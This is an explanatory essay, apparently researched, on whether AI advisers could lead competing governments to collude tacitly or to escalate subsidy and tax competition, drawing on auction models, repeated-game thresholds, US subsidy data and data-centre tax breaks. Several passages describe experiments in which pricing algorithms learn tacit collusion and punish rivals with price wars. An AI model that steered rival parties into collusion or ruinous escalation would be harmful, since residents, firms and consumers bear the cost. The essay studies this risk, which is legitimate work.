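# Would AI Advisers Push Competing Governments Toward Collusion or a Race to the Bottom?

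## What do collusion and a race to the bottom mean between governments?

Governments compete for firms and investment. A jurisdiction, meaning a government with its own power to tax or subsidise, such as a city, state or country, can offer a company money to build there, or keep its tax rates low to attract and keep capital. Some of the officials who make these choices now consult AI systems. Economists already worry about pricing software, because in experiments it has learned to keep prices high without any agreement between the firms that use it. Rival jurisdictions that take advice from AI might likewise bid less for firms, or they might bid more or carry on as before.

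Nobody appears to have measured in the field whether AI advisers push competing governments toward collusion or a race to the bottom. In the nearest published work, *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), learning programs act as the governments in a simulated economy and set the taxes themselves. The simulation involves no officials and uses no data from a real treasury. An answer therefore has to come from the economics of fiscal competition, game theory and laboratory experiments with people playing firms, and it matters at each step whether someone measured the effect or inferred it.

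### Subsidies and tax rates

In subsidy bidding, rival jurisdictions offer one firm money or tax relief to locate with them. The economist Cailin Slattery has studied this process in the United States and summarizes the work in *Bidding for Firms*, published by Microeconomic Insights. The firm hires consultants to draw up a shortlist of workable sites. It then asks each site's government what it can offer, and takes every offer to the other governments until only one is willing to keep bidding. Slattery treats this as an English auction, an open auction with ascending bids. But the largest offer does not always win, because the firm also cares about wages, taxes and roads.

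When Volkswagen was choosing a site for a car plant in 2008, it narrowed more than 100 candidates to three and then picked Chattanooga, Tennessee. Slattery (2021), in *Subsidy Competition as an Auction*, put Tennessee's package at about $558 million and the offer from the runner-up, Huntsville, Alabama, at $386 million or more.

Tax competition means setting tax rates to attract mobile firms or capital from elsewhere. Agrawal, Poterba and Zidar (2025), in *Policy Responses to Tax Competition*, define it as governments setting taxes independently and without cooperating, where those taxes affect the location of a mobile tax base. Governments also compete with subsidies. Slattery and Zidar (2020), in *Evaluating State and Local Business Tax Incentives*, point out that a subsidy is a cheaper way to win over a wavering firm than a corporate tax cut, because the subsidy goes only to that firm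 while the tax cut goes to every company that pays the tax.

A race to the bottom can start because a country gains revenue by undercutting its neighbour. Guo and colleagues assume that capital leaves a jurisdiction in proportion to the gap between its tax rate and the average rate. Take two countries that each have 1,000 of capital and tax it at 20 per cent, collecting 200 each. Suppose a gap of half a percentage point from the average moves a tenth of a country's capital. If one country cuts its rate to 19 per cent, the average falls to 19.5 and 100 of capital moves there from its neighbour. The first country then collects 209 and its neighbour 180, so the cut raises the first country's revenue by 9 but lowers their combined revenue by 11.

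The neighbour does better to match the cut, which brings in 190, than to keep its rate unchanged. Then one of them has reason to cut again. If both care only about revenue, they stop at 10 per cent, where each collects 100 and neither gains by changing its rate. This is a race to the bottom, even though the rate stays above zero. Each jurisdiction makes its best response to its rivals, and all of them end up with lower taxes, or larger subsidies, than they would jointly choose.

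A race to the bottom can occur even if governments do not respond to particular rivals. Agrawal and colleagues describe a world of very many small jurisdictions, none large enough to affect the return on capital elsewhere. Taxes there still end up too low, because each government ignores the revenue that its own low rate takes from the rest. An AI adviser could hardly bring about mutual restraint in such a world, since no single rival's response would matter. Restraint is a more serious prospect where a few jurisdictions compete repeatedly, as neighbouring states do for the same car makers.

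### A plant worth 100 to two states

Suppose two states each value a plant at 100, counting jobs, tax receipts and whatever else their officials care about, and the firm likes both sites equally. In an open auction, a state that hears of a rival offer of 40 gains by offering 41, because winning at that price leaves it with 59 and losing leaves it with nothing. The other state has the same incentive, so the offers climb to about 100, which leaves the winner with almost nothing and gives the firm the surplus.

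If both states stop at 10, the firm picks at random, so each state has an even chance of getting something worth 100 for a price of 10. Each state's expected gain is half of 90, or 45.

| Offers | State A expects | State B expects | The firm receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both climb to 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Both stop at 10 | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| A offers 11, B stays at 10 | 89 | 0 | 11 |

Every row adds up to 100, so restraint creates no extra value in this example. It moves 90 from the firm to the two states. Restraint is also fragile, because if B is certain to stay at 10, A can nearly double its expected gain by offering 11.

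Game theorists call the choice that serves a player best, given what the others do, a best reply. A one-shot equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is an outcome in which every player's choice is a best reply to the others when the contest happens once. If the firm asks each state for a single sealed offer, a pair of offers at 10 is not an equilibrium, and neither is any other pair until the offers come close to 100. (If offers must be whole numbers, a pair at 98 or a pair at 99 is also an equilibrium, which is why the figure is "about 100".) In an open auction, B may hear of the offer of 11 in time to answer it, and then the offers start rising again.

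Slattery works through an example in which the states differ, as real states do. State 1 values a firm at 3, and the firm would earn 10 there. State 2 values it at 7, and the firm would earn 7 there. Without subsidies, the firm picks State 1. With bidding, State 1 offers up to its limit of 3, which makes its site worth 13 to the firm, and State 2 wins by offering slightly more than 6. The combined value to the firm and its host rises from 13 to 14 because the plant goes to the state that values it more. But the two states' combined gain falls from 3 to slightly less than 1. Bidding can therefore improve where a plant is located, which matters when judging whether restraint would be good for residents.

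Because firms keep coming, the same states compete again and again, in what theorists call a repeated game. What a state does today then depends partly on its discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 for how much weight it gives the next round relative to this one. An expected gain of 45 from the next plant counts as 40.5 today if the discount factor is 0.9, but only 4.5 if it is 0.1, in which case the state might as well offer 11 and take the 89. Rasmussen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, makes the general point that players who discount the future steeply enough face almost the same situation as in a one-shot game.

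A patient state may hold its offer at 10 because it expects its rival to punish an offer of 11 by bidding hard for the next few plants. This is tacit coordination, in which rivals hold back without an agreement because each expects the others to retaliate if it doesn't. When the rivals are firms, economists call it tacit collusion. Governments also coordinate openly, as when Kansas and Missouri made a pact in 2019 and nearly 140 countries agreed in 2021 on a framework for a global minimum tax. The fear about AI concerns tacit coordination, which leaves no written agreement and lasts only if the rivals notice a breach and care enough about later contests.

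### Who pays when governments hold back

Colluding firms raise the price that their customers pay. Governments bidding for a plant are buyers, so when they collude by holding back their bids, the firm receives less. Competition authorities call the market version a buyers' cartel. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Purchasing Power and Buyers’ Cartels* (2022) describes how sellers get lower prices or worse terms when purchasers compete weakly. With taxes, governments look more like sellers, since a tax is part of what they charge for a location, and coordination raises that charge. In both cases, the initial effect is a loss for the firm and a gain for the public treasury.

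The reversal matters when drawing lessons from pricing experiments. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), participants played a game in which two sellers faced 60 simulated customers who would each pay up to 4. If both sellers charged 4, each earned 120. If one dropped to 3 while the other stayed at 4, the cheaper seller took the whole market and earned 180. Undercutting a price of 4 with a price of 3 is equivalent to beating an offer of 10 with an offer of 11 in the plant auction. A supracompetitive price, meaning one above the one-shot equilibrium, therefore corresponds to an unusually small subsidy or an unusually high tax.

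### Advice is different from action

Much of the alarm about pricing software comes from programs that set prices themselves. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, reran a well-known simulation of such programs and confirmed that they learn to keep prices high and to respond to a rival's price cut with a price war. An AI adviser only recommends a tax rate, an offer or a reply to a rival. An official then decides whether to follow, adjust or ignore the recommendation, and may need a legislature to approve the result.

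Normann and colleagues tested how much this difference matters, with 300 participants and a pricing program that had learned to collude on its own. Some participants set prices unaided, some could hand all their pricing to the program, and others could get its recommendations and overrule them. When two sellers both handed over control, the price stayed at 4, the most that customers would pay. But in the last of five games, the market price averaged 3.1 among unaided sellers, 2.7 among those who could delegate, and about 2.2 among those who could get recommendations. The average with delegation was below 4 because many participants declined to delegate and some undercut the program.

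The trouble in the advice group began when one seller departed from the high price. The program then recommended a low price as punishment. Participants tended to follow that advice, but they followed it less reliably when it recommended returning to the high price. The program colluded perfectly when it acted alone, but it made competition harsher when it advised people who set the prices. Laboratory participants choosing among six prices are very different from a state development agency, but the result is reason enough not to treat findings about autonomous programs as findings about advisers. The distinction also depends on what officials do in practice, because an official who accepts every recommendation unread has delegated the decision, even if the formal procedure treats the program as an adviser.

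### Three possible results

AI advice could make governments more restrained, make them bid harder or make no material difference. All three outcomes have occurred in laboratory experiments where sellers received algorithmic advice but made their own decisions. In the earlier example of the plant worth 100, officials without AI might usually stop bidding at 60, because time runs out or the legislature refuses to go higher.

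More restraint would mean offers that settle well below 60, or tax rates that stay above the one-shot level even though a government would gain in the short run by cutting them. Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, found something similar in an experiment with 129 people. In groups of three, participants chose how much to produce over 25 rounds, knowing that more output lowered the price for everyone. The one-shot equilibrium was 24.75 units each, but the three would have earned the most together at 16.5 each. Some participants were advised to choose the best reply to their rivals' last choices. Others were given that amount minus 8.25 units, without being told about the subtraction. By the end, those given the reduced amount produced less than participants in any other condition, though never as little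 as 16.5 units.

The unaided players in that experiment, however, drifted into producing more than the equilibrium amount. Accurate best-reply advice, given individually, kept output closer to equilibrium and therefore lower, although it was not designed to produce collusion. Governments could show the same pattern. In the Microeconomic Insights summary, Slattery allows that states may overestimate what a firm will bring. If an adviser persuades both states that the plant is really worth 40, the bidding will stop at about 40, and a fall from 60 will look like restraint although each state is bidding all that it thinks the plant is worth. The other states' response when one raises its bid would help distinguish the two explanations. Under tacit coordination, they should bid hard for a while and then ease off again, whereas more accurate estimates alone would give them no reason to do either.

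Harder bidding would show up as offers that climb from 60 towards 100, more rounds of counter-offers before the firm decides, and tax cuts that follow a rival's cut more quickly or go deeper. An adviser could cause this by working out best replies more reliably than a busy official does. It could also do so by accident. Hunold and Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion*, gave three competing sellers a shared price recommendation designed to help them keep prices up. One version responded to any undercut by recommending the lowest price just charged, then returned to the top price once all three sellers matched it. Sellers kept undercutting, so the recommended price kept falling, and prices ended lower than with no advice.

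If advice made no material difference, offers would stay near 60 and jurisdictions with AI advisers would fare much like comparable ones without them. Officials might be ignoring the advice, or the adviser might be recommending what they would have done anyway. But a steady average is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Hunold and Werner also tested a stricter program. After an undercut, it recommended the competitive price to everyone for three rounds, then went back to recommending the top price. The average market price was no different than in groups without advice, but outcomes varied more. Some groups became more collusive, while prices fell in groups whose members were reluctant to punish unfair behaviour. Among governments, an average over many contests could similarly hide a few pairs of states that had stopped competing and a few others that had begun to bid much harder.

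## How hard do governments bid against each other today, and who gains?

Any effect of AI advice would be a change from how governments bid today. The best evidence on current bidding comes from the United States, where states have wide freedom to subsidize firms. When states compete for an individual plant, the firm gets almost all of the gains. Yet the general level of subsidies seems to be far lower than it would be if every state fully pursued its own interest, perhaps only a tenth as high.

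### What a job costs

No complete record of these subsidies exists, so estimates depend on the method. *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (Slattery and Zidar, 2020) compares several. The economist Timothy Bartik estimated that state and local governments gave $45 billion in 2015, based on what firms would qualify for under each programme's rules. Slattery added up the subsidies listed in state budgets and tax reports and got about $20 billion for 2014, or perhaps $30 billion with local governments included. A New York Times estimate of $80 billion for 2012 was higher partly because it counted some deals twice.

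Slattery and Zidar examine 543 incentive packages that governments negotiated with individual firms from 2002 to 2017, worth $82 billion in all. The average firm received $160 million, usually spread over ten years, and promised about 1,500 jobs, which works out at $108,000 per job. The cost per job ranged from $11,500 or less in the cheapest tenth of deals to $858,000 or more in the most expensive tenth. Volkswagen's plant in Chattanooga came to about $279,000 per job.

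Poorer counties pay more per job. Counties with average wages under $40,000 paid over $350,000 per job in the average deal, while counties with average wages above $100,000 paid less than $100,000. Poor counties may pay more because they need the jobs more or because they have to make up for worse roads and fewer skilled workers, but we can't tell which from these figures.

The benefits of this spending are less clear. In the working-paper version, Slattery and Zidar compared winning counties with the runners-up and found about 1,500 extra jobs in the subsidized firm's own industry. They found no strong evidence of wider growth, although officials often justify large packages by saying that a plant will bring suppliers and shops.

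### What the runner-up reveals

The public usually learns what the winning government paid, but seldom how much the losers would have paid or where the firm would have gone without any offers. Slattery's *Bidding for Firms* (Journal of Political Economy, 2025) addresses both questions by examining the runners-up closely.

Slattery's published study uses about 400 deals from 2002 to 2017. According to a 2022 draft, Slattery began with deals above $5 million in a database kept by the policy group Good Jobs First, added others from the trade magazine Site Selection, and then read news articles and press releases about each one. For example, the database showed that Oregon gave the chip maker Microchip a property tax break worth $13 million in 2002. A magazine article supplied the number of planned jobs, 688, and the runner-up, Puyallup in Washington state.

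The auction model connects these facts to what states would pay. In the earlier example of two unlike states, State 2 won with an offer of about 6: 3 to make up for its less profitable site and 3 to match State 1's bid. In general:

winning subsidy = (profit at the runner-up's site − profit at the winner's site) + runner-up's offer

A researcher cannot split the 6 into its parts from one deal, but can do so by comparing many. Suppose Alabama wins a car plant with $100 million and Ohio wins an identical one with $140 million, and South Carolina comes second both times. If the only relevant difference between the winners is Alabama's right-to-work law, which stops employers from requiring workers to pay union fees, then car makers must value that law at $40 million. The same reasoning applies to the losing states. Suppose Indiana pays $300 million to beat Georgia for one plant and $270 million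 to beat Tennessee for an identical one, and the losers differ only in that Georgia has higher unemployment. The extra $30 million then suggests that states with higher unemployment will pay more for a plant.

Real deals differ in many ways at once, so Slattery estimates the effects jointly. According to the Microeconomic Insights summary, a state that raises its corporate tax rate by one percentage point must add about $11 million to its offer to attract an average-sized manufacturer. A state whose share of college graduates is six percentage points higher can offer a high-tech manufacturer $36 million less.

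The final step treats each contest as an auction to estimate what the plants were worth to the states. The runner-up is the location with the second-highest total of the firm's profit and the state's valuation. With the number of competing locations and the variation in second-highest totals across hundreds of contests, one can calculate how the totals vary across all contenders. Subtracting the estimated profits gives an estimate of the states' valuations.

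Slattery then simulated a ban on such subsidies. About half the firms moved, mostly to sites that were more profitable for them but in states that valued them slightly less. Total welfare (firms' profits plus the states' valuations) was 4.3 per cent higher with bidding than under the ban. But states paid firms over $40 billion for plants worth only about $13 billion more to them than those they would have had under the ban, so bidding left the states as a group about $27 billion worse off.

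The winning state keeps only its advantage over the runner-up, which is small because several similar states are competing. According to the Journal of Political Economy article, states bid away the whole surplus and the firms collect it.

Even the 4.3 per cent is generous. It falls to 1.2 per cent after a cautious allowance for the cost of the consultants whom firms hire to choose sites and negotiate, and it soon disappears if states slightly overestimate what a plant will bring. The model also assumes that every state knows exactly what a firm is worth to it, so competition in the model never sends a plant to the wrong place. Some runners-up may not have been serious candidates, because, as Slattery and Zidar note, a firm can name an implausible alternative site to push up the bidding.

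More important for the question of collusion, the model also assumes that a losing state kept bidding until it reached the most the plant was worth to it. If a state stopped early to avoid provoking a rival before the next contest, its low offer would look the same as a low valuation. Slattery's estimates therefore cannot show whether states already hold back.

### How far the United States is from a subsidy war

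Ferrari and Ossa (2023), in *A quantitative analysis of subsidy competition in the U.S.*, calculate how much states would pay in subsidies if each followed its own interests, and compare that with what states actually pay. In their model, workers and firms can move among 48 states. Each state pays part of the costs of every firm within its borders and funds this by taxing local workers. A subsidy attracts firms, which gives residents cheaper access to a wider range of goods and raises local wages. Much of that gain comes at the expense of the states the firms leave.

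They compare three cases with the subsidies that states actually offered:

| Case | Average subsidy, as a share of firms' costs | Change in real income |
|---|---|---|
| One state does what is best for itself and the others do not respond | 9.6% | +2.2% in that state, −0.2% on average elsewhere |
| Every state gives its best reply to the rest | 9.1% | −1.1% for the average state |
| All states drop their subsidies | 0% | +0.002% for the country |

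The second case is the one-shot equilibrium, which Ferrari and Ossa call a subsidy war. It would cost state governments about $475 billion a year, compared with Bartik's estimate of $45 billion for actual subsidies. Current subsidies are therefore much closer to zero than to all-out competition, which is why escalation could do far more harm than the small gain from abolishing them. But their annual cost has more than tripled since 1990.

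The gap is hard to explain if governments are self-interested. Ferrari and Ossa find that each state's current subsidy would be its best choice only if the state put a weight of under 1 per cent on its own residents, as opposed to the whole country. That is implausibly low, so either something else is keeping subsidies down or the model exaggerates what a state could gain by raising them.

Ferrari and Ossa mention two possible restraints on bidding. States may be cooperating tacitly, or they may fear that the federal government would step in if the bidding became extreme. There are also more ordinary explanations, such as that states have to balance their budgets, legislators may refuse to pay, and officials may not know how much a larger subsidy would bring in. Only tacit cooperation resembles collusion, and the study was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

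The size of the loss is also uncertain. It depends on how readily buyers switch between competing products, which determines how much a state gains by having firms nearby. Across the estimates of this willingness to switch that trade economists consider reasonable, the average state loses between 0.6 and 2.8 per cent in a subsidy war.

A deeper problem is that firms in the model charge more than their costs, so people buy too little, and the main results assume that a federal subsidy has already corrected this. Without the federal subsidy, a subsidy war would raise real income in every state, because the states' own subsidies would happen to make the same correction. Ferrari and Ossa still regard a subsidy war as a poor substitute for federal policy. The predicted state subsidies are similar with or without the federal one, so the finding that states bid well below their best replies is firmer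 than the claim that escalation would hurt.

This need not contradict Slattery's result that states bid away everything they stand to gain, because the two studies cover different subsidies. Slattery studied a few hundred large plants that firms had put up for auction, while Ferrari and Ossa studied the standard package that most medium-sized and large businesses can claim. A state can bid aggressively for one car factory and still offer modest general tax credits. Slattery's model also assumes full competition.

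If Ferrari and Ossa are even roughly right, each state could gain a lot by raising its subsidies alone. An AI adviser that aimed to maximize residents' income, and treated other states' subsidies as fixed, would therefore recommend offers far above today's. If every state took such advice, they would end up in the subsidy war that the model describes. This is an inference from a simulated economy, and legislatures would still have to fund the subsidies. But if it holds, an AI adviser could do harm simply by calculating a state's best offer more accurately than the officials it replaces.

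### What governors get out of it

Officials seem to bid to win re-election as well as to raise their residents' income. Slattery and Zidar found that a state's annual incentive spending per head rose by more than 20 per cent in half of the cases where the governor was up for re-election that year, and in a fifth of the others.

Governors can gain votes by attracting firms with subsidies. Slattery (2022), in *The Political Economy of Subsidy-Giving*, compared counties that won a subsidized firm with counties that had come second for a similar one. The sitting governor's share of the vote rose by 2 to 3 percentage points in the winning counties. The effect depended on news coverage, not on the number of jobs promised, and deals that the press ignored brought no extra votes.

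A deal announced in an election year was worth 3.6 points, about twice as much as one announced at the start of the governor's term, even though the election-year plant would not yet have hired anyone. Slattery estimates that each vote cost the state budget roughly $770. That is at least double the usual estimates for campaign spending, but a governor does not have to raise the money from donors.

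An incentive package that loses money for residents can still make sense for the governor, so an AI adviser's recommendation would depend on whose gain officials asked it to pursue.

### Do governments react to their neighbours?

In a race to the bottom, governments usually respond to each other's cuts, and tacit coordination depends even more on how rivals react. Economists have long looked for such reactions in tax rates, but their findings vary a good deal with the method they use.

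Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008), in *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?*, studied 21 rich countries between 1982 and 1999. They found that governments responded to each other's corporate taxes, but only among countries that let capital move freely across their borders. They attribute most of the fall in tax rates over the period to the removal of capital controls.

Evidence from within countries is weaker. Neighbouring places share recessions, industries and political fashions, so their taxes may move together even if none is reacting to the others. In *Tax Competition Among U.S. States*, Chirinko and Wilson (2017) tried to remove these shared influences from data for 1965 to 2006, and allowed for responses that took several years. With both adjustments, a state's taxes on capital tended to move in the opposite direction to its rivals'. Chirinko and Wilson concluded that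 the long decline in these taxes came from states responding to the same events at the same time.

Lyytikäinen (2012), in *Tax Competition Among Local Governments*, studied something closer to an experiment. Finland raised the minimum property tax rate, which forced some municipalities to raise theirs for reasons unrelated to their neighbours. The neighbours did not raise their rates in response. Older statistical methods, applied to the same municipalities, would have overstated how much they influenced each other's rates.

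Some governments may have little reason to react to a neighbor's subsidies. In Ferrari and Ossa's model, most of the states that border Illinois gain when Illinois raises its subsidies, because they buy many of the goods its new firms make. The losses fall on more distant states. Ferrari and Ossa remark that officials nevertheless sometimes worry most about subsidies in neighboring states.

Subsidy auctions differ from tax competition because the firm tells a state about the competing bid, which gives the state a clear opportunity to respond. With tax rates, a government may not notice a small change elsewhere, or may need years to pass a law in response. Tacit coordination over taxes depends on the threat of retaliation, and that threat is weak today if neighbours react as little as the American and Finnish studies suggest. Software that tracked every rival's rates and proposed a response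 to each change could make retaliation more likely.

### The contest for data centres

The largest current contest is over data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI and other online services. US states attract them mainly by exempting their equipment from sales tax. *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026) counts 36 states with some kind of tax incentive. *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026) puts the number with sales and use tax exemptions at 38 to 40.

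With an exemption of this sort, the state sets the terms in advance rather than bidding for each project. Any project that meets the terms can claim the exemption, so the total cost depends on how many arrive. Cobler and Mahajan (2026), in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*, report that the Texas exemption cost between $5 million and $30 million a year from 2014 to 2022, more than $150 million in 2023, and at least $1.3 billion in 2026. In 2023, the state comptroller expected the exemption to cost about $180 million over the whole 2027–28 budget period. The estimate for the next two years is now $3.2 billion, and Cobler and Mahajan think even that is probably far too low.

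Texas's sales tax exemption became expensive without any state having to outbid another, because lawmakers passed it when data centres were small and the industry then grew. Oversight did not keep up. Cobler (2026), in *Texas' multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing*, found that Texas had audited only 20 of the 138 qualifying data centres, and that six of those 20 broke the terms. At least 14 states do not disclose how much revenue they lose, according to a Good Jobs First report that Hong cites. That secrecy makes it hard for voters to judge the deals and for anyone to measure how intensely states compete.

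#### Is a sales tax exemption a subsidy?

Defenders of sales tax exemptions for data centres argue that the tax should fall on what households buy. If a business also pays it on machinery, it raises its prices to cover the cost, and customers then pay tax on top of tax. Many states exempt factory equipment for this reason, so exempting servers could simply treat data centres like factories.

The sums are large because the equipment wears out fast. Hong cites an estimate by the Tax Foundation, a research group, that a $5 billion data centre could easily spend more than $1 billion a year on machinery and equipment. A 6 per cent sales tax on that spending would come to more than $60 million a year, and a state that charged it while its neighbours did not would be at a clear disadvantage.

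The argument is strongest for an exemption that covers all business equipment. Many data-centre exemptions are narrower. Texas, for example, requires an investment of at least $200 million, so a small company that buys a single server still pays the tax. An exemption for only the largest buyers in one industry works much more like a subsidy than a general principle about what the tax should cover. The reported losses may still overstate what Texas gave up, since some of the data centres would have gone elsewhere without the exemption and paid Texas nothing.

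#### Why states changed course in 2026

In 2026 several states began to withdraw their tax breaks for data centres. Pennsylvania's House voted in June, with support from both parties, to revoke the state's exemption. One supporter compared the surge in projects to a "gold rush", and one legislator's home county alone had 16 proposed data centres (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry*, 2026). Corbley reports that the full legislature passed the repeal later that month (*Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them*, 2026).

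Arizona's budget froze its exemption through 2029. Virginia kept its exemption but introduced the country's first statewide tax on the electricity that data centres use (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). Washington had already ended its break for replacement servers. Governor Bob Ferguson has proposed ending the state's last break, for new data centres, but the legislature has not yet approved this. In Texas, the chair of the Senate finance committee is considering a repeal bill for the session that opens in January 2027.

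Rival states have all cut their tax exemptions for data centers within a few months, which could look like collusion from a distance. *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) reports that the changes could raise the cost of new projects by 7 per cent or more.

*Data centers dominated 2026 session* (Priest, 2026) links Arizona's freeze to public opposition to proposed projects. Ferguson gave energy bills, taxpayers' money and the environment as reasons. *States consider ending data center tax breaks* (Sowers, 2026) links the new laws to a growing backlash. None of these accounts describes an agreement between states, or a state that held back because it feared how another would respond.

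Shared pressures and voters explain the pattern better, but they are hard to separate because the same building boom raised the cost of the exemptions and made residents worry about their electricity bills in many states at once. States came to value data centres less, so they bid less for them. Chirinko and Wilson found much the same in the longer history of state taxes, where states moved together because they faced the same conditions.

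If states were coordinating, one might make its repeal conditional on repeals elsewhere, or restore its exemption once a rival began to win projects with a better one. Nothing like this has come to light, although a few months is a short time in which to see it. For now, the repeals show that offers can fall sharply across many states without coordination and without any known role for AI advice. Anyone who later credits an AI adviser with a drop in subsidies will first have to rule out a change of this kind.

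### The truce in Kansas City

States have tried agreeing to stop bidding against each other. The border between Kansas and Missouri runs through the Kansas City area, so for years a company could move a few miles and collect a subsidy from the other state without bringing the region any new jobs. In 2019 the two states agreed not to offer tax incentives to firms that moved across the border within that area. Slattery and Zidar add that both states rushed to finalize deals before the agreement.

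The truce was easier to reach because there were only two parties, each could easily see what the other was doing, and neither had much to gain from moving offices around one city. A national truce would be harder. In Slattery's simulation of a subsidy ban, many states in the Midwest and South lost most of the firms they had attracted with subsidies, while New York, California, Texas and Virginia kept all of theirs or gained more. Legislators in New York, one of the states that would benefit, have proposed a ban on such subsidies and urged other states to join. Regional agreements may be more realistic. Slattery and Zidar cite research that found harmonizing taxes within regions could achieve most of the gains of harmonizing them nationally.

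The rivalry in Kansas City resumed in 2024, when Kansas legislators approved bonds to cover up to 70 per cent of the cost of new stadiums for the Chiefs and the Royals. Both teams, the area's football and baseball sides, played in Missouri. Missouri responded in 2025 with an offer to pay up to half the cost of keeping them, and that December the Chiefs announced that they would move to Kansas. Whether or not the offers broke the letter of the 2019 agreement, that public promise did not stop the two states from bidding again for an employer already in the area once the prize was big enough.

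## When can rival governments hold back without an agreement?

Tacit coordination, which lacks even a public promise like the one between Kansas and Missouri, can last only if each government does better by holding back than by undercutting its rivals. Economists have worked out when this is true, mostly for taxes on capital.

### A contest that happens once

The standard model of tax competition comes from Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986), in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*. In the model, a country is divided into many small, identical jurisdictions. The national stock of capital is fixed but can move freely between them, and local governments pay for public services by taxing the capital within their borders. Each government assumes that the others will leave their taxes alone and that it is too small to affect what capital earns nationally,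 so it is sure that raising its own tax would drive capital away.

Suppose a government expects to lose 2 per cent of its capital if it raises the tax by a tenth. In the model, it stops raising the tax when the last dollar of services is worth this much to residents:

1 / (1 − 0.02/0.10) = 1.25 dollars

Residents would pay a dollar for services worth $1.25 to them, but each government keeps its tax on capital low because it fears that capital will leave. If they all raised the tax together, capital couldn't avoid it by moving, and its owners would bear the whole cost. Instead, every jurisdiction has fewer services than its residents want, and none has gained capital by keeping its tax low.

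Governments in this model choose once and expect no response, so they have no way to discourage each other from undercutting.

### Two governments that meet again

Catenaro and Vidal (2003), in *Implicit Tax Co-ordination Under Repeated Policy Interactions*, model two governments that set their taxes repeatedly. Both governments care only about revenue, and the world's stock of capital is fixed.

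A country with capital k produces A × k^α. A stands for its land, labour and productivity. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and determines how quickly extra capital becomes less useful. Capital moves until it earns the same after tax in both countries:

(1 − t₁) × α × A₁ × k₁^(α−1) = (1 − t₂) × α × A₂ × k₂^(α−1)

Here t is the tax rate on income from capital. If country 1 cuts its rate, capital flows in. Each new machine there earns less before tax than the last one, and the flow stops when the after-tax returns are equal again. Each government knows this and picks the rate that brings in the most revenue, given the other's rate. If the countries are identical, they both end up at the one-shot equilibrium rate:

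t = 2(1 − α) / (2 − α)

With α at 0.5, the rate is two-thirds. With α at 0.8, it is only one-third, because returns fall more slowly as capital arrives, so a tax cut attracts more of it. These rates are high compared with real ones, partly because the governments in the model ignore the tax's effect on incomes and the total amount of capital never shrinks. The model is useful for comparing competing with holding back.

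If α = 0.5, A = 1 and each country starts with one unit of capital, each government collects 0.333 a year at the equilibrium rate. If both charged 90 per cent, each would collect 0.45. But if they set rates only once, both would undercut. A government that expects its rival to charge 90 per cent does best by charging about 81.5 per cent. It then attracts more than three-quarters of all the capital and collects 0.507, while its rival's revenue falls to about 0.30.

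In the repeated game, each government can charge 90 per cent for as long as the other does, and go back to the equilibrium rate for good if the other ever undercuts. Game theorists call this a grim-trigger strategy. Undercutting now brings one good year followed by lower revenue in every later year. Holding back is the better choice if

δ ≥ (T_D − T_C) / (T_D − T_N)

where δ is the discount factor, T_D is the revenue from the best deviation, T_C is the revenue when both keep to the coordinated rate, and T_N is the revenue in the one-shot equilibrium. The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from undercutting, here 0.057. The bottom is that gain plus the 0.117 that the government loses in each later year. The threshold is therefore about 0.33. A government that gives next year at least a third of the weight of this year would keep its rate at 90 per cent.

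Less ambitious restraint requires less patience:

| Rate both governments charge | Best rate for undercutting | Revenue if both hold | Revenue in the year of undercutting | Lowest δ that sustains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68.1% | 0.350 | 0.351 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 73.4% | 0.400 | 0.415 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 0.450 | 0.507 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 95.5% | 0.495 | 0.659 | 0.50 |

If governments do coordinate tacitly, rates slightly above the competitive level are the easiest to sustain and would also be the hardest for an outsider to notice.

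### The plant contest, repeated

The same formula works for subsidies. In the earlier plant example, each of the two states expects to gain 45 if both stop at 10, while a state that offers 11 gains 89 once. If its rival then bids hard for every later plant, both states gain almost nothing from those plants. The states will therefore hold back only if their discount factor is at least (89 − 45)/89, or about 0.49.

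If five states all offer 10, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so its expected gain is 18. A state that offers 11 instead still gains 89, so the threshold rises to (89 − 18)/89, or about 0.80.

The discount factor applies to the wait between contests, which may be long. If a state gives next year 95 per cent of the weight it gives this year, and a suitable plant comes along every five years, its discount factor from one plant to the next is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 0.77. That is enough for restraint among four states, which requires 0.75, but not among five.

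Officials may be less patient than this. A governor who expects only an even chance of being in office for the next contest, and who cares only about plants won before leaving, has a discount factor of about 0.39. Even two such governors would fail to hold back. Eggert and Itaya (2011), in *Tax Rate Harmonization, Renegotiation and Asymmetric Tax Competition for Profits*, suggest that elections make real governments short-sighted in this way. Slattery's finding that governors gain votes when they land a plant is consistent with this.

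Restraint is also harder when the prize is unusually large. Suppose a plant worth 1,000 appears, both states would normally stop at 100, and all later plants will be worth the usual 100. A state that offers 101 gets 899 instead of an expected 450. It needs a discount factor of about 0.91 to give up that extra 449 in return for 45 per later plant. The Kansas City stadium contest fits this pattern, although one case cannot show that the size of the prize was the reason.

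These thresholds assume that the rivalry has no known end. If both states knew which plant would be the last, neither would have a reason to hold back on it, so neither would have anything to protect by holding back on the one before.

They also assume that a state sees its rival's offer only after the firm has signed. If the firm keeps the winning offer secret, the losing state can't tell whether it was outbid or unlucky, since it expects to lose half the time anyway. That makes it hard to carry out a threat to punish high offers. If the losing state instead hears of the offer of 11 before the firm signs, it can reply with 12, so the first state may gain nothing by going above 10. In that case, even impatient states might hold back. A firm that wants a bidding war therefore benefits from telling each state about the other's offer only if the states respond by bidding.

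### When the jurisdictions are unequal

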